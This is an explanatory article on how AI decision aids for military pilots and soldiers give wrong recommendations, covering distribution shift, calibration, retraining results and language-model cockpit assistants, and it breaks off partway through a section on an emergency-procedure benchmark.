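# Wrong recommendations from AI decision aids for pilots and soldiers: causes, detection and testing

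## What AI decision aids for pilots and soldiers do

An AI decision aid is software that recommends an action, or marks or ranks what its user should attend to, and leaves the decision to the user. In military aircraft, such aids look up emergency procedures, suggest routes and describe the enemy formation ahead. For soldiers on foot, they place markers over the view of the terrain in an eyepiece, or pick out possible targets in a drone's video. Most were still prototypes in October 2026.

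Cockpits have had narrow automation for decades. Newer aids use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Developers hope these aids will handle situations nobody listed in advance. Mykel Kochenderfer, whose laboratory at Stanford University builds one, called the approach "very promising" in a CNN report that KEYT carried, but said the industry "has a long way to go" in making it more robust.

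Decision aids do not include systems that act on their own. FlightGlobal describes one such system, made by Reliable Robotics, that automates every phase of flight in a Cessna Caravan and that the Air Force is testing under a $174 million deal. A decision aid can cause harm only if someone acts on its wrong output or assumes nothing is wrong because it gave no alert.

### One recommendation, from sensor to action

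Soldiers who suspect that an enemy vehicle is behind a ridge can use a decision aid to search for it. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes how the US Army handled such a search in an experiment at Fort Irwin, California. A small drone took off, flew to the area and searched it without a pilot, while software picked out possible targets in the imagery, a process the Army calls aided target recognition (AiTR). The detections appeared on the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that soldiers already carry, and a soldier could choose which one to nominate for an attack. The recommendation can go wrong at any point as it passes from the sensor to the model, the display, the soldier's judgement and finally the action.

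An enemy can destroy or jam a drone's sensor and can block its GPS. The U.S. Army's *UAS sensor protection key initiative for Army's C5ISR Center* treats a drone with dead sensors as out of service. Dust or haze is more dangerous than a dead sensor, which everyone notices, because the camera still delivers a picture and the model still produces an answer from it.

An image-recognition model assigns a label to a picture, often with a confidence figure. It may miss a camouflaged vehicle or label a tractor as a tank. A common cause of such errors is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it receives in use. Aids built on language models, which generate text from patterns learnt from very large collections of writing, can also make mistakes. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of such models on emergency procedures in a simulated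 cockpit, the models left out steps and followed general flying knowledge where the handbook for that aircraft required something else.

An AI aid can detect a vehicle correctly and still show its position wrongly, for instance with an icon that is fifty metres off or that marks where the vehicle was two minutes ago. Spoken advice may not be heard at all. This happened, with no AI involved, before an airliner and a Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington in 2025. Fox News, citing the federal investigation, reported that the helicopter's pilots never heard a correct instruction to pass behind the jet because another transmission had blocked it.

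The soldier then decides whether to accept the aid's marker, and may accept a wrong one or dismiss a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, makes acceptance more likely. Even a sound decision can end badly if the crew moves the wrong lever, or if the targeted vehicle drives into a village before the shell lands.

### Measuring the errors

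The six terms in the table cover most aspects of an aid's mistakes. The first four describe the aid, and the last two, commission and omission errors, are mistakes made by the person using it. All the cases and figures are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | In a cockpit | In the infantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of the aid's recommendations that are correct under stated conditions | In a simulator, 95 of 100 checklists that the assistant proposes fit the fault | By day in open desert, 80 of 100 vehicles marked as tanks are tanks |
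| Hit rate | Share of real targets or faults that the aid flags | The assistant flags 18 of 20 fuel leaks | The detector flags 45 of 50 buried mines |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that the aid flags wrongly | The assistant reports a fire on 2 of 1,000 flights with healthy engines | The gunsight marks 30 of 1,000 passing birds as drones |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy | Of the diagnoses offered at 90% confidence, nine in ten prove right | Of the "tank, 90%" labels, only six in ten are tanks, so calibration is poor |
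| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice | The crew shuts down the healthy engine because the assistant named it | A rifleman fires on a friendly patrol that the display marks as hostile |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the aid gave no alert | The crew flies on with falling oil pressure that the assistant did not flag | A squad walks onto a mine that the detector left unmarked |

Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones* describes a project to give troops, vehicles and ships target recognition against small drones. One of its aims is to tell drones from birds. For an earlier counter-drone system, the Army's engineers wanted "high probability of detection and low false alarms", according to MilitarySpot. These goals conflict because lowering the threshold at which the software marks an object makes it detect more drones but also mistake more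 birds for drones.

The U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* describes an AI aid meant to free soldiers from scanning for threats by hand so they can attend to the wider situation. This is a considerable benefit in a minefield, but it also makes each missed hazard more dangerous, because the soldiers who might have spotted it are looking elsewhere.

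Reliability depends on more than the aid. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the share of real targets among everything the sensor passes over. The share of markers that are correct is then

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the software's hit rate *h* is 90% and its false-alarm rate *f* is 5%. On a test range with 500 target vehicles and 1,000 harmless objects, it would mark 450 targets and 50 harmless objects, so 90% of its markers would be correct. In countryside with 10 targets and 1,000 harmless objects, it would mark 9 targets and 50 harmless objects, so only about 15% of its markers would be correct, even though the software and both rates are the same. A reliability figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the conditions in which it was measured.

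A single error also differs from a deviation, which is a lasting departure of an aid's advice from the accuracy it showed in testing. An aid with 95% reliability will be wrong once in twenty recommendations on average, so one wrong recommendation is no sign that its accuracy has changed. Four or more errors in twenty would be suspicious, because if errors are independent, an aid that is still 95% reliable makes that many in fewer than 2% of such runs. But a run with three errors or fewer is only weak evidence that the aid's reliability has not fallen. An aid that had fallen to 80% would still produce such a run about four times in ten, and a crew that saw only those runs would have little reason for alarm.

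### Assistants in the cockpit

Stanford's assistant has had the most carefully arranged flight trial. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes it as software that runs on an iPad and answers a pilot's questions during an emergency. The software searches the manuals for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The pilot decides what to do with the answer. The team says it worked extensively to reduce hallucinations, which are made-up claims that language models tend to state confidently.

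Twenty-four students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios designed for the study, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to learn how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults. They tested rare and cascading failures only in a full-motion simulator because staging them in the air was too dangerous, so the flights covered only milder problems. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results and promised a paper, but none appears to have been published by October. By then they had built a version with speech and vision capabilities, so the results will describe an earlier version.

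An earlier design from the same group, *LeRAAT* (2025), went further by giving a language model live flight data and weather from a simulator along with the manuals. It showed its recommendations in an overlay window. Such an aid can misinterpret the state of the aircraft as well as the manuals.

Measurements of how these aids affect safety come from simulators. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues put 23 pilots through recreations of fatal accidents. An assistant with a simple interface, which alerted the pilots unprompted but sparingly, improved safety dramatically. A naive implementation could increase the number of fatal accidents because the language model hallucinated. A simulator study of 23 pilots cannot establish how large either effect would be in service, but the results are evidence that an AI assistant's safety depends on how it is designed.

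Murdock, a decision aid from the Californian company Beacon AI, has flown on working military aircraft. A News reports that it flew for 20 hours over five flights on three KC-46A aerial refueling tankers in August and September 2026. Murdock takes data from the aircraft's electronics without altering flight-critical systems or touching the controls. According to Segye Ilbo's *스타워즈 R2-D2 현실화?*, Murdock is carried in a portable case, guides crews through checks while taxiing and taking off, and helps with route planning and crew fatigue. In an earlier announcement, Beacon AI promised route recommendations that avoid hazardous weather. The crew keeps all authority. Matt Cox, the company's co-founder, has compared Murdock to Tesla's Autopilot, although Murdock, unlike Autopilot, does not steer.

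The account of the tanker flights comes from the company's statement. It establishes that the equipment worked aboard and that crews flew with it, but it does not include the number of right or wrong recommendations.

Raft's Starsage gives advice by voice. Human air battle managers on the ground normally watch radar and intelligence and tell fighter pilots where to fly. In August 2025 the Air Force and Navy let Starsage do part of that job for pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s. Fox News reports that pilots checked in, and that the software compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne. When asked for a "picture call", a summary of the enemy formation, it described a single group of five aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario and was available if pilots asked.

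The aircraft were real but the sensor feed was simulated, so the test did not cover the false or broken tracks that a real radar gives. The performance claims come from Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, who said that Starsage improves accuracy and cuts decision times from minutes to seconds. She also said that the Washington collision "never would have happened" with this technology. That is hard to believe, because the helicopter crew missed an instruction that a controller had already given, and a better source of instructions does not clear a blocked radio channel. For an earlier exercise, ExecutiveBiz relayed that human operators found Starsage's communication "nearly flawless" over degraded audio, but this describes how clearly it spoke, not whether its picture of the situation was correct. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) also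 raises the concern that faster decisions may displace strategic judgement.

### Markers and targets for soldiers

The Army's main effort to put such advice in front of soldiers' eyes is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). It replaces the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that made some testers nauseous. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reports contracts of $159 million for Anduril and $195 million for Rivet. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said troops want to see their own side, waypoints, safe and unsafe zones, and "all of the bad guys that somebody has located".

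A "safe zone" marked in a soldier's eyepiece is a recommendation about where to stand, though it hardly feels like advice. The soldier still decides whether to follow it. The marker is only as accurate and current as the report behind it, which may have come from another soldier or from an algorithm.

Anduril's equipment is the furthest along of any publicly reported. Army Rangers tried company-owned sets near Seattle in early August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Anduril will deliver 170 redesigned prototypes, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027, and the Army could choose a product in fiscal 2028. Rivet has delivered 70 prototypes of its smart glasses, its chief executive said in Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The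 glasses are meant to give cues for targeting and navigation, and to show the steps of repair jobs that a soldier rarely does. The vendors have published claims about weight, field of view and the number of button presses, but not about how often a marker is wrong.

Other products are further from use. In Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026), Smack Technologies describes a forearm screen that offers "decision options", but the company had no working prototype after about four months of work.

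AiTR has a longer record. *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*, a U.S. Army article, lists the C5ISR Center, the Army's laboratory for sensors and communications, among the first to field AiTR in Iraq and Afghanistan. The version for small drones had not reached units as of August 2025. Since then, ExecutiveGov reports, the center has tried AiTR for drone missions with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The center trains the models on imagery from varied environments so that they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions, but it released no accuracy figures with these announcements.

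The 4th Infantry Division has been using AiTR in a prototype command system. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, the division's commander described software that could identify tanks after a week spent training the models. Such quick adaptation is useful, but it also means that success on that terrain and against those vehicles is weak evidence of how the software will perform elsewhere.

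Some tools find a target and then propose what to attack it with. In the U.S. Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats*, a platoon leader enters the commander's guidance and the software matches drones to threats by range, target priority, probability of kill, ammunition and battery life. The Army credits it with cutting mission time from minutes to seconds. MilitarySpot reports that a battalion commander made a similar claim about Project Shrike, which detects targets for artillery. Like the vendors' claims, these are about speed, though they are somewhat better evidence because they come from users and government engineers.

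### Seconds to decide, and little to learn from

A pilot responding to a warning light cannot set aside a doubtful AI answer, open the source or ask a colleague, as an office worker could, and waiting can be harmful too. The time an aid saves is the time its user would need to check it. Stanford's assistant helps because the pilot no longer has to search the manual, but searching the manual is how the pilot would find out that the assistant was wrong. Showing the source passage beside the answer would shorten the check, though someone would still have to read it while flying.

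Pilots also have little attention to spare. Traditional Army aviation headsets play radios, intercom, alerts and warnings through one audio channel, and DVIDS's *Army Aviators Take Flight with 3D Spatial Audio* quotes a research pilot on the strain of being "up on four radios". Soldiers may also have nobody to ask. Smack intends its forearm screen for operators who have lost contact with their commanders, when the aid's suggestion might be their only second opinion.

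Pilots and soldiers often cannot tell from the outcome whether a recommendation was right. Sometimes they can, as when the right checklist puts out a warning light. But a crew that diverts on an aid's advice and lands safely may never learn whether the diversion was necessary, and a soldier who calls for fire on a marker beyond a ridge may never see what was there. Targets that the software missed go unnoticed unless they do harm, which limits developers as much as users. Developers can calculate a hit rate on a test range because someone knows how many vehicles are hidden there, but nobody has that number in combat.

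## How recognition systems drift when conditions change

An aid's advice can get worse even if nobody changes its software. An image-recognition model is normally fixed once training ends, so it gives the same picture the same label every time. But when the season changes, the unit moves or the enemy repaints its trucks, the model's accuracy in the field can fall below what developers measured on a test range, and if the drop lasts, it is a deviation.

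To separate the causes, statisticians treat the conditions on the test range as a probability distribution *P* over pairs of an input *x*, such as a thermal picture, and a true answer *y*, such as "tank". They can write it in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*).

Here *P*(*x*) is how often each picture turns up, and *P*(*y*) is how common each kind of object is. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the chance of each answer for a given picture, and *P*(*x* | *y*) describes how each kind of object looks. Distribution shift means that *Q*, the distribution in use, differs from *P*. New training pictures help with some shifts but not others, so it matters which part differs.

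### New pictures of familiar targets

In a change of inputs, or covariate shift, the pictures differ but the right answer for each picture does not:

*P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*), but *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*).

A recognition model can mislabel a snow-covered tank if its training pictures included none. Training adjusts the model's calculation only until it labels the training pictures correctly, so it does not ensure correct labels for pictures unlike them.

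The Pentagon had this problem with Project Maven, its program for finding objects in drone and other imagery. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. These are press accounts of earlier versions of the software. A fair comparison between soldiers and Maven would also need the soldiers' accuracy in snow, since snow makes tanks harder for people to see too.

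In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) ran a more controlled test of smoke and darkness, on a civilian task. They applied optical models of smoke, dust, rain and low light to two collections of daylight aerial photographs made for search-and-rescue research, one of them with actors playing injured or lost people, and ran three detectors on the results. Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students and their work is a preprint, but they released their code and results for others to check. On one of the two datasets, the detectors lost at most 11% of their hit rate in simulated rain. When the simulated light fell to about a twentieth of its original level, none of the detectors found anyone in either dataset. They also report 2 detections among 759 people in 300 real night photographs.

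How murky an image looks is a poor guide to how badly a detector will perform on it. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same level, but one detector's hit rate was 39% under smoke and 6% under dust. The boxes it still drew were mostly on the person, so it usually failed by drawing no box rather than a visibly misplaced one.

Viewing angle has been a particular problem for radar. Synthetic aperture radar uses radar echoes to build a picture of the ground, even through cloud and at night. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small turn of the vehicle or the sensor can change which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) compared 14 sets of training angles while holding the amount of data fixed. Accuracy depended on the gap between the new angle and the nearest training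 angle, not on the number of angles in the training set. For a developer with a limited budget, this favours spreading data-collection flights over the angles that the unit will use.

Background can matter as much as angle. On MSTAR, a long-used collection of radar pictures, networks score about 99% under standard conditions. But MSTAR's vehicles all stood in a single grass field, and a network can rely on accidental links between a vehicle type and the ground around it, which vanish when the vehicle moves. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, removes much of this advantage. Earlier methods fell well short of 99% on it even under standard conditions, and accuracy dropped significantly when networks trained on simple backgrounds were tested on complex ones. Its developers had found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

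A thermal camera shows differences in temperature, so an object fades from view when it reaches the temperature of its surroundings, an effect known as thermal crossover. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested a detector that searches thermal video for small drones. It missed 38% of the drones with normal thermal contrast and 65% of those in crossover, though other differences between the scenes may account for part of the gap. Crossover goes beyond pure covariate shift because it also makes the correct answer less clear, since a faint smudge could be a drone or a cloud. Better training can help a detector use a weak signal, but it cannot recover contrast that the sensor never recorded.

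Not every change in conditions does harm. *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026) reports that body heat stands out more clearly in thermal cameras in winter.

### Fewer targets among the same objects

A change in how common targets are, or label shift, leaves the look of each kind of object alone:

*P*(*y*) ≠ *Q*(*y*), but *P*(*x* | *y*) = *Q*(*x* | *y*).

Suppose an aid marks enemy vehicles with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its unit moves from a sector where 20% of the objects in view are enemy vehicles to a rear area where 1% are. Of every 1,000 objects in the first sector, the aid marks 180 enemy vehicles and 40 other objects, so 82% of its alerts are correct. In the rear area, it marks 9 enemy vehicles and about 50 other objects, so only 15% are correct.

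As in the earlier comparison of a test range with open countryside, the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed, so an engineer who measured them again in the rear area would find nothing wrong. The soldiers would also see fewer markers, about 59 per 1,000 objects instead of 220. To bring the share of correct alerts back to 82% at the same hit rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

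Moving the other way, from the rear area to the sector with many targets, makes it more likely that an unmarked object is an enemy vehicle the aid missed. The rate rises from about one in 940 to one in 39. Users can trust the markers more in that sector, but they have much less reason to assume that an unmarked object is not an enemy vehicle.

The false-alarm rate seldom stays the same when a unit moves, because new terrain usually changes the software's inputs as well as the number of targets. Tractors, for example, may trigger false alarms more often than boulders do.

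### The same picture with a new meaning

A change in what an appearance means, or concept shift, alters the right answer for a picture that looks exactly as it did before:

*P*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Q*(*y* | *x*).

Suppose an army captures some of the enemy's armoured vehicles and uses them itself. The aid still recognises the type correctly, but it also marks the captured vehicles as hostile. If 99 in 100 vehicles of that type were hostile during testing and 70 in 100 are hostile today, the marker will be wrong 30 times in 100 instead of once, even when the image is sharp.

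More photographs of the vehicle would not solve this, because its shape no longer shows which side is using it. Retraining on up-to-date labels would at best teach the model to assign 70% confidence to "hostile". To do better, the aid needs other information that distinguishes the two sides, such as recognition panels on the captured vehicles or position reports from their crews.

### Worn sensors, old maps, updates and deception

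Conditions can also change inside the equipment. Wojazer and Vermaak describe a Ukrainian unit whose interceptor drone's camera failed mid-mission because of frost. The crew noticed at once, but a scratched lens, slowly growing image noise or an automatic adjustment that works as designed is harder to notice. In one thermal sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the contrast of the whole picture jumped, probably because the camera had readjusted its gain, and the detector stopped detecting a drone that remained plainly visible in the following frames.

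Misalignment affects aids that combine two cameras. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of tiny aerial targets, shifted the infrared picture against the colour picture by up to 12 pixels in each direction. About 84% of the benefit of combining the pictures remained, and a statistical bound on the error of separating the classes rose from 3.7% to 5.4%. These figures measure how separable the classes are, not how a working detector performed, but they suggest that small offsets cause gradual losses. Misalignment does more harm when an aid marks objects on a map. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, the marker for an object a kilometre away will be about 17 metres from the object's true position, even if the model labels the object correctly.

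Maps and target lists go out of date even when sensors work properly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times account linking a 2026 strike on a school to failures in ageing military databases. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. Whatever part AI played in choosing that target, an aid that relies on an outdated record will repeat the record's error, and checking the aid's image recognition will not reveal it. Some targeting experts hope software could help by comparing military records with public maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to review.

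Software updates can cause a shift even when they don't change the model. A thermal sensor typically records each point in 12 to 16 bits, and the camera compresses this to 8 bits for display and storage. An update that changes the compression changes every picture that reaches the model. Lenhard and colleagues found that the makers of public datasets often don't document this processing, so a developer may not know how the model's training images were processed. If an update changes the model itself, the old test results are for software that the unit no longer uses.

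An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* described Russian trucks painted with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint puts the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training pictures. A person can easily recognize the painted trucks, but the software would need thousands of new pictures, and the enemy could then change the pattern again. The experts quoted expect the paint to have an effect but give no measurements.

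Making a model more tolerant of unfamiliar appearances can lead it to apply labels too broadly. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy pointed out that a model trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. Enemies can also plant misleading information in the data an aid uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception among the causes of skewed data in military decision software.

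### Why the stated confidence stays high

In late 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a well-known military example of shift, an experiment with a targeting program. Defense One first reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) covered it that December. The program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it then received data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time.

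The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence, not the accuracy that the Air Force had expected. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Simpson said, and he blamed the training data. Military Times later wrote that the 25% came from "real conditions", but Simpson described a change of data within a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered the accuracy. It is also nearly five years old. It is still useful as an example of the gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence, which follows from the way many classifiers calculate confidence.

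Such a classifier computes a score *z* for each label on its list and turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If a classifier with only two labels scores "missile" at 2.2 and "truck" at 0, its confidence in "missile" is 90%. Scores of 12.2 and 10 also give 90%, because only the difference counts. The percentage therefore measures how far the winning label is ahead of the others, not whether the picture resembles anything in the training set. An unknown object seen from above may look little like a missile and even less like a truck, and the formula will turn this small advantage into a high percentage.

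To measure calibration, researchers need a set of predictions with known answers. They sort the predictions into groups by stated confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|,

where group *m* contains *n*ₘ of the *N* predictions, *a*ₘ is the share that is correct and *c*ₘ is the average confidence. Suppose an aid makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is exactly right, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. If every prediction in Simpson's experiment carried a confidence of 90%, the ECE was 65 points.

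A low ECE can hide a serious fault. Suppose three quarters of the test pictures were taken by day and one quarter at night, and predictions at 90% confidence are right 98% of the time by day but 66% at night. Overall, they are right 90% of the time, so the ECE is zero even though the aid is badly overconfident at night. Testers therefore have to calculate the ECE separately for each condition. Detectors are harder to check because a vehicle they miss has no stated confidence. For the vehicles they do mark, testers must decide how closely a box has to match its target to count as correct. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) describes a version of the ECE that accounts for the box's position.

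Good calibration on familiar data offers little protection when conditions change. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network for reading handwritten and photographed digits had an ECE of about 1.5 points on the kinds of image it was trained on and 16.2 points on another collection of digits. Reading digits is very different from identifying missiles, but the researchers found higher errors on new data in all three of their image tasks. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that changed conditions can also make a detector underconfident, so that a user discards correct detections. A standard repair, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number before converting them to percentages. Developers choose that number using labelled examples from the conditions where the system will be used, and a unit that has just reached new ground lacks such examples.

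An aid can lose its calibration just because targets become rarer. If its "90%" is accurate where 20% of objects are targets, the odds that such an object is a target are 9 to 1. Where only 1% of objects are targets, those odds are multiplied by (1/99) / (1/4), which gives about 0.36 to 1, or a true probability of 27%. The same calculation can correct the aid's probabilities without new pictures, provided somebody can estimate how common targets now are.

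### How much retraining repairs

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much performance models lost when conditions changed and how much they gained from adaptation. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a vehicle detector on three collections of thermal images taken from drones and tested it on two others in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted car detectors trained on aerial images of New Zealand to images of Utah. Lenhard and colleagues, who worked mostly with thermal images of drones in flight, switched from one image collection to another.

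The table gives their results as average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers calculate it by lowering the detector's threshold step by step and averaging the share of correct markings over the whole range of hit rates. The studies differ in how close a marking must be to the true position to count as correct, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Change | No adaptation | Synthetic or partly labelled local images | Fully labelled local images |
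|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eker and colleagues | Thermal images from a familiar viewpoint | 50.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| Eker and colleagues | Thermal images from only 5–20 metres up | 25.6 | 41.6 | 52.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | New Zealand to Utah, four detectors | 53.1–63.2 | 68.8–75.4 | – |
| Lenhard and colleagues | Same sites and flights, different thermal camera | 45.9 | – | 69.0 |
| Lenhard and colleagues | Grey thermal images to false-colour ones taken from the air | 1.0 | – | 41.8 |

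Eker and colleagues' detector scored 63.3 on familiar data. Comparing it with a detector that also trained on local thermal images is a fairer way to measure its loss on new data than subtracting its new scores from 63.3. Both detectors are tested on the same images, so differences in difficulty between test sets don't affect the result. By that measure, the shift lowered the score by 17 points in the milder case and 27 in the more severe one.

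Real local images helped most, but they are hard to get in war. The researchers therefore tried converting colour photographs of the new area into artificial thermal images. The best mixtures of artificial thermal and greyscale images recovered about 70% of the loss in the milder case and 60% in the severe one. One conversion method made the detector worse than no adaptation, because it sometimes moved the vehicles in the image without moving their labels. No conversion method can determine from a colour photograph whether an engine has been running.

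Fang and colleagues also found that adaptation can make a detector less accurate. One detector scored 53.1 without adaptation. Three methods that used no labels from Utah lowered its score to between 29.0 and 49.2, while the researchers' own method raised it to 69.3. Their method generates artificial images of the new area and needs people to record only whether each real picture contains a vehicle, which takes far less work than marking every vehicle. The targets were ordinary cars, so the gain for camouflaged military vehicles could be smaller.

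In the false-colour row of Lenhard and colleagues' results, the detector missed 99.9% of the drones. Colour processing may explain part of this, but the viewpoint and scenery changed as well. Their comparison of two cameras is more informative because both cameras filmed the same flights. Performance fell mainly when a detector trained on the first camera was tested on the second, and barely fell in the reverse direction.

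The choice of training pictures affected scores more than the choice of a newer or larger network. On one test set, seven networks trained on the same data scored between 64.8 and 75.9, while one network trained on five different sets of data scored between 13.1 and 74.7. On the first camera's images, a detector trained on a larger and more varied collection scored 75.1, against 62.5 for one trained on that camera's own images, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers required a closer fit between the boxes. Even the best configurations missed more than 40% of the drones in the collection they were trained on.

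In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), the areas a network marked as targets overlapped the true targets by 29% to 61% on three common datasets, but by only 0.1% on satellite images of tiny ships. Scores on several similar benchmarks can therefore be a poor guide to performance on different kinds of images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that the first large benchmark for tracking drones from the ground contains only images taken in clear air, so even an excellent score on it doesn't show how well a system works in fog.

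*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reviews research that generally favours training on bad-weather images over cleaning up each picture before detection. But the benefit may not extend far beyond the conditions in the training set. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on mildly darkened photographs, the hit rate in the darkest simulated setting rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. The retrained detectors did no better on real night images, and some lost accuracy in other conditions.

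Armies are trying to update their recognition models faster. ExecutiveGov reports that the C5ISR Center used soldiers' feedback to adapt its AiTR software during a trial with an operational unit. The supply of labelled pictures limits how quickly models can be updated. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures. Defense One noted in 2021 that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. CSET lists scarce combat data as a limit on military AI generally. The first unit to encounter a new vehicle, or the first snow of a campaign, will therefore usually have to use a model that has not been trained on either.

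## How language-model assistants and automated planners give wrong advice

An assistant that writes out an emergency procedure can go wrong in more ways than an image-recognition model, because its answer has many steps and one bad step can ruin the answer even if the rest are correct. Planners that match aircraft and weapons to targets have the same weakness.

### From a warning light to a written procedure

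*LeRAAT* is a simulator assistant from the Stanford group that later flew its software in a Learjet. It runs beside a simulated Airbus A320neo and stays in the background until a master warning or caution comes on or the pilot asks for help. It then collects the flight data, the autopilot's settings and the aircraft's fault messages, and looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports.

The software then searches the manuals. The developers had already split them into short, overlapping passages and used a second model to turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In an emergency, the software converts its query the same way and selects the ten passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A language model, GPT-4o in the published version, receives these passages and the flight data and writes short advice, one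 word or piece of a word at a time.

The search can return a procedure that has similar wording but does not apply. The handbook for the Cessna 172S, a common single-engine aircraft, has separate procedures for an engine failure just after take-off, a restart in flight and a landing without power. They are on successive pages and share much of their vocabulary. A pilot whose engine fails 300 feet above the runway needs the first and has no time to read the other two.

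Splitting a manual into passages can also separate a step from its condition. The Cessna handbook lists the steps for restoring power after an electrical fire under a heading that limits them to cases where the fire is out and the flight needs electricity. If a passage begins just below that heading, the assistant can retrieve the correct steps without the condition that makes them safe. Overlapping passages make this less likely but don't rule it out.

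The live data may have gaps too. *LeRAAT*'s developers had three professional pilots fly two simulated emergencies. In one, the assistant identified a possible fuel leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the other, it advised a crew with two failed hydraulic pumps to continue the landing, because more systems might fail if they stayed in the air. The pilots valued the diversion advice but wanted the assistant to have runway directions and current notices to pilots, which can include runway closures. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the emergency sooner than those who did not. The developers did not call this a measure of success, since bad advice can also be quick to follow. They published no error rates.

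When the retrieved passages lack a detail, the language model may invent one, because it produces likely text whether or not a source supports it. For an engine failure just after take-off, the Cessna handbook gives 70 knots with the flaps up and 65 with them down. An assistant could write "75 knots" just as fluently. *LeRAAT* warns that such inventions are hard to identify without a separate check. Its safeguards are restricted prompts and the pilot's final authority, but the pilot may have no time to check the speed.

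### Seventy-three emergencies from memory

Researchers at Beihang University built *AeroCopilotBench* to test whether language models can carry out an entire emergency procedure. They wrote 73 tasks from the handbooks of the Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole, covering engine failures, fires, electrical faults and other emergencies. In each task, an imaginary captain flies the aircraft while the model reads the instruments and sets the switches. Each of 12 models attempted every task three times.

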